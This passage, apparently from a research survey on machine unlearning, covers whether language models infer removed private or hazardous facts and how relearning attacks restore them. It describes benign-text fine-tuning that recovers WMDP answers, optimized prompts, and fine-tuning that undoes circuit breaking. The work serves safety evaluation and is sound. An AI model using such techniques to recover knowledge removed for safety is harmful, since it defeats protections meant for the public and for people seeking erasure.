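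The objection is strongest when the only facts about her are ones she is content to share, and general statistics supply the rest. Unlearning data about her would not prevent that kind of guess. Experts on differential privacy, which adds random noise to published statistics to hide any one person's contribution, took a similar position in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, their response in a dispute over the 2020 US census.

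Hazardous knowledge that a model can still deduce should, in principle, count as retained, because unlearning fails its safety purpose if the model leads a user from harmless premises to a dangerous conclusion. However, in the Harry Potter experiments, removing every supporting fact sometimes left the model barely usable.

An expert could also draw many of these conclusions from a textbook without the model. A more useful measure is how much the model helps someone who could not make the deduction alone, compared with a model retrained without any version of the hazardous content. The minimum cut has not been tested this way. Its targets were mostly single relations between two fictional characters, and a dangerous capability is unlikely to break down into such simple links.

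## Inferring removed knowledge from scattered hints

Suppose the company has deleted every document that states the woman's diagnosis, along with every fact that strictly implies it. Four remarks about her remain in separate documents: she stopped driving for a year, sees a neurologist, asked a concert hall to turn off its strobe lights, and never swims alone. Each remark has other explanations, but together they suggest epilepsy.

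Someone who read all four remarks could be fairly sure of the diagnosis. Suppose 1 percent of people have epilepsy, and each remark is five times as likely to be true of someone who has it as of someone who doesn't (both figures are invented). The odds start at 1 to 99 and rise fivefold with each independent remark, so after four they are 625 to 99, a probability of 86 percent. A language model trained on the remarks may reach the same conclusion. If it does, even a model retrained without any version of the diagnosis will supply it, because the remarks aren't versions of the diagnosis and so remain in the training data.

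### Three ways to reach an unstated conclusion

A user can paste the four remarks into the prompt and ask what might explain them. A capable model could then answer even if it had never trained on anything about the woman, so unlearning her data can't prevent this.

The user can also ask only about the woman, and the model can write down facts it recalls from training before it answers. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) isolated the effect of this recall by collecting the facts that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote down while reasoning and filtering out those that gave away the answer. It then supplied the rest to the same model with reasoning switched off. An auditor could use this procedure to find which kept facts lead a model to the diagnosis.

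*Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) defines out-of-context reasoning as reaching a conclusion that takes non-trivial reasoning when none of that reasoning appears in the context window. The reasoning may happen during training or in the forward pass, which is the computation that produces the next token.

### A city known only by its distances

*Connecting the Dots* (2024), by Johannes Treutlein, Dami Choi and colleagues, is the founding experiment on scattered hints. The researchers gave labels such as "City 50337" to Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to state the distance and direction between each labelled city and cities that kept their names. In one example, City 50337 is 16,900 kilometres from Sydney. The named cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, and the researchers added noise to the distances so that the model couldn't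 match them with memorised figures. No training text identified the labelled cities.

Three exact distances usually fix a place on a globe. The first narrows it to a circle, the second to two points, and the third to one. The models were fine-tuned on far more, about 5,000 examples per city. When researchers asked which city a label stood for, with no distances in the prompt and no written steps, ten fine-tuned models gave the right name 56 percent of the time on average, compared with 20 percent for picking one of the five cities at random. The models also gave the correct local food a probability of 57 percent when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries, although the fine-tuning data never mentioned food.

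For most questions, the researchers set a baseline by asking about the wrong label and recording how often the model still gave the right answer. GPT-3.5 also beat its baselines on the other four tasks, though sometimes only slightly.

| Task | Training examples | Hidden fact | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | Outcomes of flips | A coin's chance of heads | Low accuracy, but the model's probabilities separated biases of 0.7 and 0.8 in 22 of 24 runs |
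| Functions | One input and its output | A formula such as x + 14 | Correct definitions for most simple formulas, trouble with more complex ones |
| Mixture of functions | Three input-output pairs, with no function named | Which two of five functions produced the data | Poor, but above the baseline |
| Parity | Whether a sum of variables is odd or even | Each variable's value, 0 or 1 | 80 percent probability on the right value, against 50 for guessing |

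The coin task shows that the models can pool weak evidence, since telling a bias of 0.7 from 0.8 with 90 percent confidence takes at least 122 flips. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the researchers ran on both, but scores varied widely between runs and prompts. When a question required feeding one learned function's output into another, GPT-3.5 beat the baseline by only 6 percent.

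The models essentially failed on the cities, coins and parity tasks when given up to 200 of the same examples in the prompt, again without written steps. They therefore probably worked out the hidden facts during fine-tuning, rather than recalling the examples and combining them when questioned. Treutlein and colleagues chose the tasks to bring out learning from training data, so the comparison doesn't mean that reasoning in the prompt is generally weaker.

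GPT-3.5 had already learned a great deal about Paris, so fine-tuning only had to connect a new label to a familiar concept. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and Clive-Griffin looked for the cause inside models. According to the summary on the website of MATS, a research training programme, adding a fixed vector to a model's activations is enough to produce the effect, even in a task that seems to need different behaviour in different situations. A fine-tuning set devoted to one subject could easily teach a model such a vector, but it is much less clear that four remarks among billions of pages could.

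### Facts that models fail to combine

*Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reported a far more negative result. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on the birth years of people with invented names and on statements that two of them were born in the same year. They then asked the model for conclusions that follow from exactly two of those facts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the three simpler tasks.

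| Conclusion required | Guessing | Facts in separate training texts | Facts side by side in training | Facts in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether two people share a birth year, from both years | 50.0 | 50.8 | 51.8 | 100.0 |
| A person's birth year, from someone born in the same year | 5.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 100.0 |
| Whether two people share a birth year, from a third person's match with each | 50.0 | 50.5 | 52.5 | 89.3 |

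The model could do the reasoning, so Hu and colleagues tested whether recall was the problem by training the model to write out the relevant facts before answering. Accuracy rose to 93.5 percent on the first task but stayed near chance on the other two because the model never recalled the right intermediate person. They connect this to the "reversal curse", in which a model that learns "A is B" often can't produce "B is A".

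The largest model in that study had 13 billion parameters, so size might explain the contrast with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) gives reason to doubt that size is the whole explanation. The researchers fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on pairs of invented facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", with each fact in 30 wordings. All four models recalled the single facts. When asked for the birthplace of Russ's spouse, they usually answered correctly if they wrote out their reasoning steps, but did no better than chance if they didn't.

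Two changes helped Llama 3 8B. It had some success without written steps when both facts appeared in the same training document. It also reached about 20 percent when the invented fact led to a real one. For example, a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, and the question asked who created Scala. The model could recall only about 65 percent of the real facts, so it made roughly a third of the connections it could have made.

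The number of hints and the way they combine probably matter more than the disagreement between the studies suggests. A model can lose many of the thousands of distances that point to the same city and still identify it, but it needs both facts in a two-fact chain. A private fact could be inferred in either way. "She attends this clinic" and "the clinic treats only epilepsy" form a chain with one private and one public link, the kind that Llama 3 sometimes completed. The conclusion would be easier to learn from a news item that mentions both facts than from two separate pages.

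### From symptoms to an explanation

The four remarks about the woman are separate observations that epilepsy would explain, not steps in a chain, and inferring that explanation is abduction. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, tested abduction with three invented chatbots. Pangolin replies in German, Albatross gives wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on descriptions of the chatbots, without any examples of their replies. Then they filled the prompt with replies in one style and asked the model its name.

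GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84 percent of the time after one or more German replies, up from 49 percent with no replies, so the evidence strengthened an existing preference. It failed to identify the other two chatbots, and GPT-4o mini identified none of the three.

This test put the observations in the prompt, whereas the remarks about the woman would be in the training data. A second experiment came closer to her case by training GPT-4o in stages to use more words that begin with vowels. Half the words used by the model that had read the descriptions began with vowels after four stages, compared with seven stages for a model that had not read them. The first model also named itself Axolotl more often at first, but this faded in later stages. Imran and colleagues suggest that later training may have overwritten what the model had learned about the chatbots. One model identifying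 one chatbot is weak evidence that a model would diagnose someone from remarks in its training data.

### Newer models

Models have since become much better at combining facts without writing out their reasoning. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, posted around the start of 2026, Ryan Greenblatt asked models questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. GPT-4 answered 9.7 percent of the two-step questions correctly, Claude Opus 4 answered 31 percent, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 percent. On three-step questions, they scored 3.9, 7 and 34 percent. Every model was at or near chance on four-step questions.

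The results for Opus 4 and Gemini came from prompts that added the numbers 1 to 300 after the question, which gave the model more computation before answering. Without the numbers, Gemini scored 46 percent on two steps and 18 percent on three. Greenblatt counted any answer with visible reasoning as wrong but could not switch Gemini's reasoning off completely, so some hidden reasoning may have inflated its score. These models are about a year old, and Greenblatt expected the scores to keep rising.

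The questions used well-known facts that the models had learned in pretraining, which may be why the results are so much better than with invented facts. They also test chains of facts, so they don't show how well a current model would combine many vague hints. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* reports similarly mixed results. Models that had seen relations such as a < b and b < c only in training mostly beat chance on conclusions such as a < c, but not consistently.

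Small models are poor at combining facts, even when the prompt contains every fact they need. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a prompt with three birth years, three statements that someone was born in the same year as someone else, and a question asking for a year. Guessing among the three years scores 33.3 percent. The best models, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training, reached about 50 percent without writing out intermediate steps, and adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage over guessing. Many unlearning experiments use models of this size or smaller. If a small model fails to infer a removed fact, a developer has little reason to expect that a large model trained on the same remaining documents will also fail.

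### Grammar after the direct examples are gone

Most of these experiments added facts by fine-tuning. In studies of grammar, researchers instead delete every sentence they can find that contains a particular construction, train a model from scratch on the remaining text, and test whether it still prefers correct uses of that construction to incorrect ones. This design resembles retraining without any version of the removed content.

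Sindlinger and colleagues describe several such studies. Misra and Mahowald removed phrases like "a beautiful five days", and the models still learned the pattern from related constructions. Patil and colleagues filtered a range of constructions out of an 83-million-word Wikipedia corpus and also found that models generalised. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), which reports on this filtering method, describes the resulting accuracy losses as relatively low, even for small models.

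Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, identified some of the sentences responsible. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they used influence functions to rank the training sentences, then removed the 60,000 most influential ones that did not contain the phenomenon, about 2.5 percent of the corpus. After retraining, accuracy fell by a median of about 12 points more than after removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The models did worse without this indirect evidence even though direct examples stayed in the training data.

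For the five phenomena with enough direct examples to compare, removing 60,000 indirect sentences also did more damage than removing 60,000 direct ones. This should worry a developer who deletes only documents that state the content. However, a search for partial matches might find many of the indirect sentences, because they met some of the structural conditions for the phenomenon at a median of 4.7 times the rate of the random sentences.

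In a study that Sindlinger and colleagues also describe, Oba and colleagues inserted invented words into the training data and found no such generalisation. Models that saw a word in direct examples, with the form "<w> loves herself", learned the pattern, but models that saw it only in related sentences, such as "<w> helping the child loves herself", failed on the direct form. A likely reason for the difference is that a grammatical rule applies to thousands of words, so related evidence appears throughout a corpus, while only a few sentences give evidence about one invented word. A private person is more like the invented word in this respect, because few sentences concern them.

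### Private facts and long procedures

The city and parity tasks show that a model can recover a small hidden fact from many consistent hints. The woman's diagnosis is also a small fact, because the model has already learned what epilepsy is and only has to connect it with her. But there are only four hints about her, compared with about 5,000 for City 50337. Treutlein and colleagues didn't try to find the smallest number that works, so fewer than 5,000 may work, but nothing in their results suggests that four would be enough.

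Models can sometimes recall real facts without a document that states them. Sindlinger and colleagues cite Christoph and colleagues (2025), who found that models recalled facts even when a search found no text naming both entities. Christoph and colleagues attribute this to models favoring common answers and to transfer from related facts. For a rare illness, favoring common answers would mostly produce wrong ones.

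A developer could test the private case by inventing a few hundred people, giving each a hidden health condition, and scattering four remarks that hint at it through the pretraining corpus. After training, the developer would ask the model about these people's health and compare its answers with those for invented people described in remarks that don't hint at a condition. The difference would estimate how often the model infers a condition from four such hints.

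A long technical procedure is much harder to infer than a city. Suppose it has 20 steps that no document states, and a model infers each correctly with probability 0.8, the figure from the parity task. If the steps are independent, the model gets all 20 right about 1 percent of the time. Treutlein and colleagues also judged that safety-relevant cases would need far more complex reasoning than the models of 2024 showed. None of the experiments above tested such a procedure.

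That arithmetic is less reassuring if ordinary textbooks state most of the steps, or if a user can check each step and ask again. It also applies only when the model makes the inference without writing out its steps. GPT-4o could not combine two invented facts without written reasoning but usually could with it, so a safety test of an unlearned model should allow at least as much written reasoning as users can get from it.

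## Relearning tests: recovered knowledge or new teaching

A model that fails every question about the woman's epilepsy may still store the diagnosis in its weights. A relearning test checks for this by fine-tuning the unlearned model on a small amount of text and repeating the questions. If the text covers her job and her town but not her health, and the model then names her illness more often than guessing would explain, the diagnosis can't have come from the text and was probably in the weights before the fine-tuning.

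Surviving derivatives, such as summaries and paraphrases, may be what kept the removed content in the model, and a relearning test can use them as training material to restore it. They also make the result harder to interpret. If a news item states a diagnosis of epilepsy, for example, a model that names epilepsy after training on the item may have just learned it there rather than recovered it. A derivative is better test material when it leaves out the detail being tested, as a plot summary leaves out the novel's sentences.

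### Answers restored by text that lacks them

Earlier relearning tests usually fine-tuned the model on the forget set itself. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, instead used text that didn't contain the answers, a procedure they call benign relearning.

One test used gradient ascent to unlearn ten TOFU authors, then fine-tuned on text that left out every question-answer pair naming a chosen book by each author. After light unlearning, fine-tuning restored the missing titles more than 70 percent of the time. Heavier unlearning made them harder to restore. One model had listed "Le Petit Sultan" among an author's books before unlearning and gave "Tensor Law" afterward. It returned to "Le Petit Sultan" after fine-tuning on pairs that mentioned only another of his books. The author is invented and the title is hard to guess, so this is strong evidence that the model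 had kept the title through unlearning.

In one test of hazardous knowledge, researchers fine-tuned unlearned models on general paragraphs that a GPT model had written from public articles. The paragraphs did not directly answer any test question. A language model graded answers to 70 WMDP questions from 1 to 10. The average score was 1.27 after gradient ascent and 6.2 after relearning. Zephyr-7B, one of the two original models, scored 5.92.

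That rise probably overstates the recovery of facts. Gradient ascent had left at least some answers close to gibberish, and the judge rated an answer's quality and relevance, so restoring fluent English would have raised the score too. The test also didn't include a model without the knowledge for comparison.

A third experiment shows how repetition in the training data helps a model recover unlearned text. Hu and colleagues trained a model on strings of common first names in which "Anthony Mark" appeared between one and seven times, then unlearned the strings. They fine-tuned the unlearned model on passages that stopped at "Anthony" and counted how often it continued with "Mark".

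| Relearning steps | Pair appeared once | Three times | Five times | Seven times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 12 | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| 17 | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

The single-appearance column serves as a control because "Mark" is a common name that the model might have produced by chance. If rewordings have the same effect as these exact repeats, a diagnosis that appears in several documents will be easier to restore than one that appears in a single post.

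The Harry Potter test is closest to the case where a summary survives. The researchers trained a model to memorise an excerpt from one of the novels, made it unlearn the excerpt, and then fine-tuned it on generated facts about the main characters. The model again reproduced parts of the excerpt word for word, although the facts contained none of the excerpt's text.

### Training on some facts and testing others

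Deeb and Roger (2024) define removal strictly in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning method. The method has removed the answer if the mutual information I(U(θ); Y) = 0, meaning that a different answer in the training data would not have predictably changed the final weights. Deleting the blog post and retraining fails this standard if the news item remains, because a different diagnosis in the news item would have led to different weights.

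In one test for removal, researchers unlearned five groups of 157 facts, fine-tuned the model on four groups and tested it on the fifth. The facts have to be independent, so that learning four groups doesn't help the model guess the fifth. For example, the year Pac-Man came out gives no clue to the year Juan Carlos became king of Spain. Fine-tuning on the four groups may undo a general suppression of such facts, which would make the fifth group accessible too.

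They summarised the results as a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model on the fifth group / accuracy of the original model on the fifth group,

with both models fine-tuned on the other four groups first. They tested Llama 3 8B with RMU, with gradient ascent plus training on retained text, and with training on wrong answers. For facts that the model had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent for all three methods, in runs where accuracy on retained material had fallen by no more than 5 percent.

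A recovery rate includes lucky guesses. Suppose the original model scores 75 percent on four-option questions and the unlearned one scores 66. The recovery rate is 66/75, or 88 percent. But if we subtract the 25 points expected from guessing from each score, the unlearned model has regained 41 of 50 points, or 82 percent.

The correction matters more for another of Deeb and Roger's datasets, for which they first taught the model the birth years of people with randomly generated names. Two of the methods had recovery rates below 35 percent, while RMU's stayed high. A model that had never learned the birth years reached at most 31.2 percent accuracy after the same fine-tuning, so if the original model answered nearly every question correctly, the two methods came close to complete removal. Deeb and Roger therefore warn that tests on fine-tuned facts may make unlearning look more robust than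 it is for pretrained facts. This concern applies to TOFU, which consists entirely of fine-tuned facts.

In an earlier version of the birthday dataset, a few names appeared more than once with different dates. With that version, fine-tuning recovered the birth years. After a reviewer asked about the duplicates, the researchers replaced them, and fine-tuning no longer recovered the birth years for two of the three methods.

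The test can also miss stored facts if a method hides each one separately. The researchers tried to create such a case by training a model to withhold some people's birth years while still giving other people's. Accuracy on the withheld years fell from 98 to 35 percent, but fine-tuning brought it back to 83 percent, so the test still worked in this case.

For private facts, a company could run the relearning test on a batch of erasure requests by fine-tuning the model on some people's diagnoses and then asking it about the others'. The company would need permission from the first group, since the test trains a model on the information they wanted removed.

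### Topic and sentence form

Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, BLUR, to measure how much the choice of fine-tuning text matters. They used closely related text, loosely related text and meaningless Lorem Ipsum filler. For Harry Potter, the closely related text described the main character, and the loosely related text was general material about wizards and magic. The table gives the results for gradient ascent. The score is ROUGE-L recall against the original model's answers, so it measures how closely the model returns to its old wording, whether or not that wording was correct.

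| Removed content | Before relearning | Closely related text | Loosely related text | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Hazardous knowledge (WMDP) | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Famous people (RWKU) | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Closely related text generally restored the most. Contrary to the paper's statement that relearning raised the score in every case, filler lowered it for famous people with all three unlearning methods.

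Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found a flaw in this comparison. The sets of text differed in size, and each model trained on its set once, so the larger sets produced more weight updates. When they gave every set the same number of updates and recorded the best score during training, the advantage of closely related text largely disappeared. On Harry Potter, filler did about as well as closely related text.

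They then separated topic from sentence form in TOFU. The target questions asked for the full name of an author born in a given place on a given date. One set of fine-tuning texts asked other things about the same authors, and the other set asked for the full names of different authors. To measure how alike two sentences are in form, they used

similarity = 1 − (single-character edits needed to turn one into the other) / (length of the longer one).

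The average similarity to the target questions was 0.23 for the first set and 0.45 for the second. The second set restored more names with all three unlearning methods. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, questions about the same authors restored nothing, while questions about strangers restored the names within a few updates.

The stock phrases that the answers share probably explain this. Unlearning raised the loss on phrases such as "The full name of the author is" more than on the names themselves. Training on the same phrase with other authors reverses that increase, and the model then produces the unlearned names again.

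The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of form. The texts about the same authors include sentences such as "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City", which give the tested fact in reverse, so the reversal curse may have kept the models from using them. TOFU's questions are also far more uniform than web pages. Still, an auditor who fine-tunes only on text about the woman could miss a diagnosis that would return after training on similarly worded sentences about other patients.

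As a remedy, Yoon and colleagues propose rewording the target questions in many ways before unlearning. After 50 steps of unlearning with the reworded questions, none of the names came back. This is compatible with the earlier finding that paraphrases in the *training* data make a fact harder to remove, because here the paraphrases are in the texts the developer unlearns.

Paraphrases may be poor material for relearning. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) compared several kinds of fine-tuning text and found that paraphrases of the forget set restored little, while original forget-set examples mixed with retained text restored the most. A surviving paraphrase might therefore help a model retain content more than it helps the model relearn it.

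### When the test itself teaches

All of these tests assume that fine-tuning would not raise the score of a model that never had the content. Feng and colleagues showed that this assumption can be false. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy on the remaining questions rose significantly, although it had no forgotten knowledge to recover.

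Perhaps the model learned which kind of option tends to be correct, since all the authors came from the same generator. The set has ten questions per author, so some of the remaining questions may also have been about authors in the fine-tuning data. Either way, the same rise in an unlearned model could easily be mistaken for recovery.

Optimised prompts raise the same problem. An attacker might search for a 100-token string that makes a model answer WMDP biology questions. With a vocabulary of 32,000, each token carries about 15 bits, so the string can carry about 1,500 bits. Specifying the right one of four answers takes 2 bits, so the answers to 55 percent of roughly 1,300 questions take about 1,430 bits and could in principle fit in the string.

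That is only an upper limit, but the researchers also demonstrated the effect. They fine-tuned a copy of a small model on the test questions, used seven of those questions to optimise a prompt on the copy, and gave the prompt to the original model. The original model's accuracy rose from 39.9 to 53.8 percent with no unlearning involved.

Feng and colleagues propose a principle of minimal information injection, under which an evaluation should add as little information to the model as possible. They also propose that researchers set and report a budget for what they add. Some relearning results remain valid under this principle. Feng and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which fine-tuning on five texts from the retain set raised an RMU model's accuracy on WMDP biology questions from 29.9 to 62.4 percent, close to the original model's 64.4 percent. Five ordinary texts could hardly have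 taught the model the answers to about 400 more questions, and Feng and colleagues accept the result as a sign of weak unlearning.

Their second principle is to test the model in the ways people will use it. After fine-tuning, unlearned models regained their original accuracy when the researchers scored the letter of the chosen option. When they compared the probabilities of the answers' full text, accuracy did not recover in the same way, particularly after NPO. Hu and colleagues likewise restored an RMU model's multiple-choice answers but not its sentence completions. Letter scores can recover because the model has become better at picking options, an ability much less useful to an attacker than being able to write an explanation.

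### A controlled comparison

A control can separate knowledge that fine-tuning taught from knowledge it recovered. The developer fine-tunes the unlearned model and a comparison model on the same text with the same settings, then tests both on the same 100 four-option questions. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned model | 25% | 60% | 35 points |
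| Retrained without any version | 25% | 35% | 10 points |
| Retrained without the originals | 90% | 91% | 1 point |

The model retrained without any version had nothing to recover, so its 10 points measure teaching. The other 25 points of the unlearned model's rise count as recovery:

(60 − 25) − (35 − 25) = 25.

A model that knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest scores k + (1 − k)/4. By this formula, the unlearned model knows 47 percent of the answers and the control knows 13 percent, so the test has recovered about a third of the answers. With 100 questions, the 95 percent range for the 25-point difference is roughly 12 to 38 points from chance alone, which is narrow enough to show that recovery took place but too wide to measure it closely.

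The model retrained without the originals would be the wrong control, because it has learned the content from reviews and summaries. If the developer compares final scores, the unlearned model looks safe because it scores 31 points below the control. If the developer compares how much each model's score rises, 34 points count as recovery, including the 10 that the model newly learned from fine-tuning, because the control starts at 90 percent and has little room to improve. Both results depend on how much of the content a model can learn from the surviving derivatives.

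The subtraction assumes that both models learn equally well from the fine-tuning text. If unlearning has damaged a model's general ability, it may learn less than the control, and the difference will then understate recovery.

Retraining a large model as a control is expensive, though a developer who filtered the subject out before pretraining already has a control model. A partial check that doesn't require retraining is to add questions about comparable facts the model can't have learned, such as the illnesses of invented people. Any improvement on those questions beyond chance comes from the fine-tuning.

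### When nothing comes back

A failed attempt at relearning may only mean that the attack was weak. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, fine-tuning with plain stochastic gradient descent recovered nothing from any model, including one trained only on retained data, but fine-tuning with the AdamW optimiser did recover content. Deeb and Roger tried a range of learning rates and kept the best result for each method. With a wider search, they also recovered knowledge from a model trained to resist fine-tuning. A claim that content did not return should therefore state which settings the auditor tried.

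A model can also appear to resist relearning because unlearning damaged it. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) applied one relearning attack to 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The attack raised accuracy on hazardous questions by 27 percentage points in the model unlearned with RMU and by 30 in one unlearned with a variant of RMU. Models whose general behaviour had collapsed regained little, but they were no longer useful.

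Even among working models, the size of the rise in accuracy can be misleading. A model that goes from 60 to 65 percent has a smaller rise than one that goes from 25 to 55, but it ends with higher accuracy. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore compares methods at points where their accuracy after unlearning is nearly equal, and reports how accurately the relearned models answer questions about facts outside the fine-tuning text.

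### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can also look for retained content in a model's activations. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) measured how far activations moved during unlearning and whether they moved back. After a single unlearning request, the activations of Yi-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model, had hardly changed. The table shows the results after 100 consecutive requests, using gradient ascent at two learning rates, which set the size of each weight update. Distance is the average shift from the original activations on the forget set.

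| Measure | Original | Lower rate: unlearned | Lower rate: relearned | Higher rate: unlearned | Higher rate: relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget-set accuracy | 78.9% | 9.1% | 80.0% | about 0% | 2.1% |
| Retain-set accuracy | 65.5% | 6.2% | 65.0% | 0% | 1.8% |
| Distance from original | 0 | 11.5 | 1.4 | 133.2 | 104.6 |

Accuracy had collapsed at both rates, but the distance after unlearning indicated which model would recover. The rise to 80 percent is poor evidence of retained content by itself, because the researchers retrained the model on the forget set, which gave it the answers. The return of retain-set accuracy to 65 percent is more informative because it happened without further training on the retain set. Unlearning had therefore probably suppressed much of the model's ability without destroying it.

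Xu and colleagues also found one case where forgetting seemed permanent and did limited other damage. Forget-set accuracy fell to 37.8 percent and rose only to 46.9 percent after fine-tuning on retained text. They did not report fine-tuning on forget-set text in that case, though their other experiments suggest it would have been a stronger attack.

Distance from the original model shows how much unlearning changed it, but retraining without the removed data would change it too. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) therefore compared unlearned image classifiers with ten models retrained without one class of CIFAR-10 pictures. They measured similarity with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which is near 1 if two models treat the same pairs of images as similar and near 0 if their patterns of similarity are unrelated. They also fine-tuned the models on five images of the removed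 class and counted how many passes over those images it took to reach 90 percent accuracy on new ones.

| Model | Accuracy on removed class | CKA with retrained models | Runs that recovered | Passes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0% | 0.800 | 7 of 10 | 44–48 |
| Selective synaptic dampening | 0% | 0.603 | 3 of 3 | 25–35 |
| POUR-D, which unlearns in the activations | 0.02% | 0.630 | 2 of 3 | 15–16 |
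| SCRUB | 0% | 0.517 | 3 of 3 | 4–5 |
| Amnesiac unlearning | 0% | 0.087 | 0 of 3 | not reached |

Any model can learn the class from five labelled images, so the retrained models serve as the baseline. Models unlearned with selective synaptic dampening or POUR-D recovered the class faster than that baseline, which suggests they had kept some knowledge of it. The SCRUB model recovered it fastest, but its accuracy on the other classes fell to zero, so it may just have started labelling everything as the removed class.

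The amnesiac model was the least like a retrained one and never recovered. A low CKA therefore indicates a difference from retraining, but it doesn't show that the content remains. Yong and colleagues also caution that falling within the normal range of retrained models doesn't mean a model has passed a test of complete forgetting.

A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, needs the same control. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, unlearned a CIFAR-10 class by training on random labels. The model's accuracy on the class fell to zero, but a probe still identified 92.5 percent of pictures from that class. A probe on a model retrained without the class identified 77.4 percent, because features learned from other pictures are useful for new classes. Only the 15-point difference suggests retained content. In the same test on CIFAR-100,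 the probe identified 79.0 percent on the unlearned model and 85.2 percent on the retrained one, so it gave no evidence of retention.

Probes can also miss content. Deeb and Roger note that probes on RMU models have low accuracy even though people have extracted the knowledge with carefully written prompts.

A control was easier to build in the image studies than it would be in a text study. The image studies removed every training picture of a class, so no derivatives remained, and a model retrained without the originals was also retrained without the content. A novel or a diagnosis can survive in summaries and paraphrases, and a model retrained without the originals could still learn the content from those. An unlearned model that still had the content could therefore look normal beside the retrained one, in both its activations and its answers.

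## Filtering a whole subject out before training

Several of the tests above need a model retrained without any version of the removed content, which almost nobody has at large scale. The closest practical approach is to filter a whole subject out of the corpus before training. A filter for hazardous biology looks for the subject instead of a list of named documents, so it can remove a textbook chapter, a lecture transcript and a forum discussion along with the original paper. But it leaves in any material on the subject that it fails to recognise, and it removes harmless documents that resemble the target.

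### Keywords, then a classifier

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built such a filter and trained language models from scratch on the remaining text. They aimed to remove the knowledge that the biology part of WMDP tests. WMDP also comes with 24,453 scientific papers on those subjects, which gave the researchers examples of what to remove.

In the keyword stage, a language model listed technical terms from about 15,000 of the papers. The researchers dropped terms that are also common in general biology papers, which left 6,178. A program then searched every document in the corpus for these terms. About 92 percent of the web documents contained fewer than two of them and went straight into the training set.

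In the classifier stage, a small language model reads the remaining documents and estimates the probability that each contains the target knowledge. It was trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. Almost all the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, so the researchers had another model rewrite many of them as lectures, exams and articles to help the classifier recognise the content in other forms. They removed any document with an estimated probability above about 1 percent, because they preferred removing too much to missing something. Building and running both stages took less than 1 percent of the computing needed to train one model.

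Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained first on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of scientific papers. The strong filter skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more keywords, which was 8.42 percent of documents in the first phase and 9.36 percent in the second. The weak filter was the same in the first phase but used the classifier in the second, where it removed 4.96 percent.

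| Model | WMDP biology, multiple choice | WMDP biology, options hidden | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Blind guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The multiple-choice column leaves out 405 of the 1,273 questions because three other models had picked the right option without seeing the question. For the next column, the researchers computed the probability of each answer separately, so the model could not compare the options.

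With the answer options hidden, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On multiple choice, they kept about half of the unfiltered model's 18-point lead over guessing. To check whether the filtered models were just less used to multiple-choice questions, O'Brien and colleagues trained both filtered and unfiltered models on almost 99,000 more documents in that format. Scores rose by about 2 points for each, so the difference between them probably reflects knowledge. The filtered models' remaining lead over guessing could come from documents the filter missed, from inference based on ordinary biology, or from skill at spotting plausible options.

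### Teaching the subject to a filtered model

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the WMDP papers for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this training for more than ten times as long as models protected only by methods applied after training. Because the papers contain the removed content, any rise in a filtered model's score could be new learning rather than recovered knowledge. But fine-tuning on Wikipedia text unrelated to biology left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

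The same Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its internal activations on hazardous text. This is good evidence that filtering had prevented the models from learning much of the content, whereas circuit breaking had hidden it.

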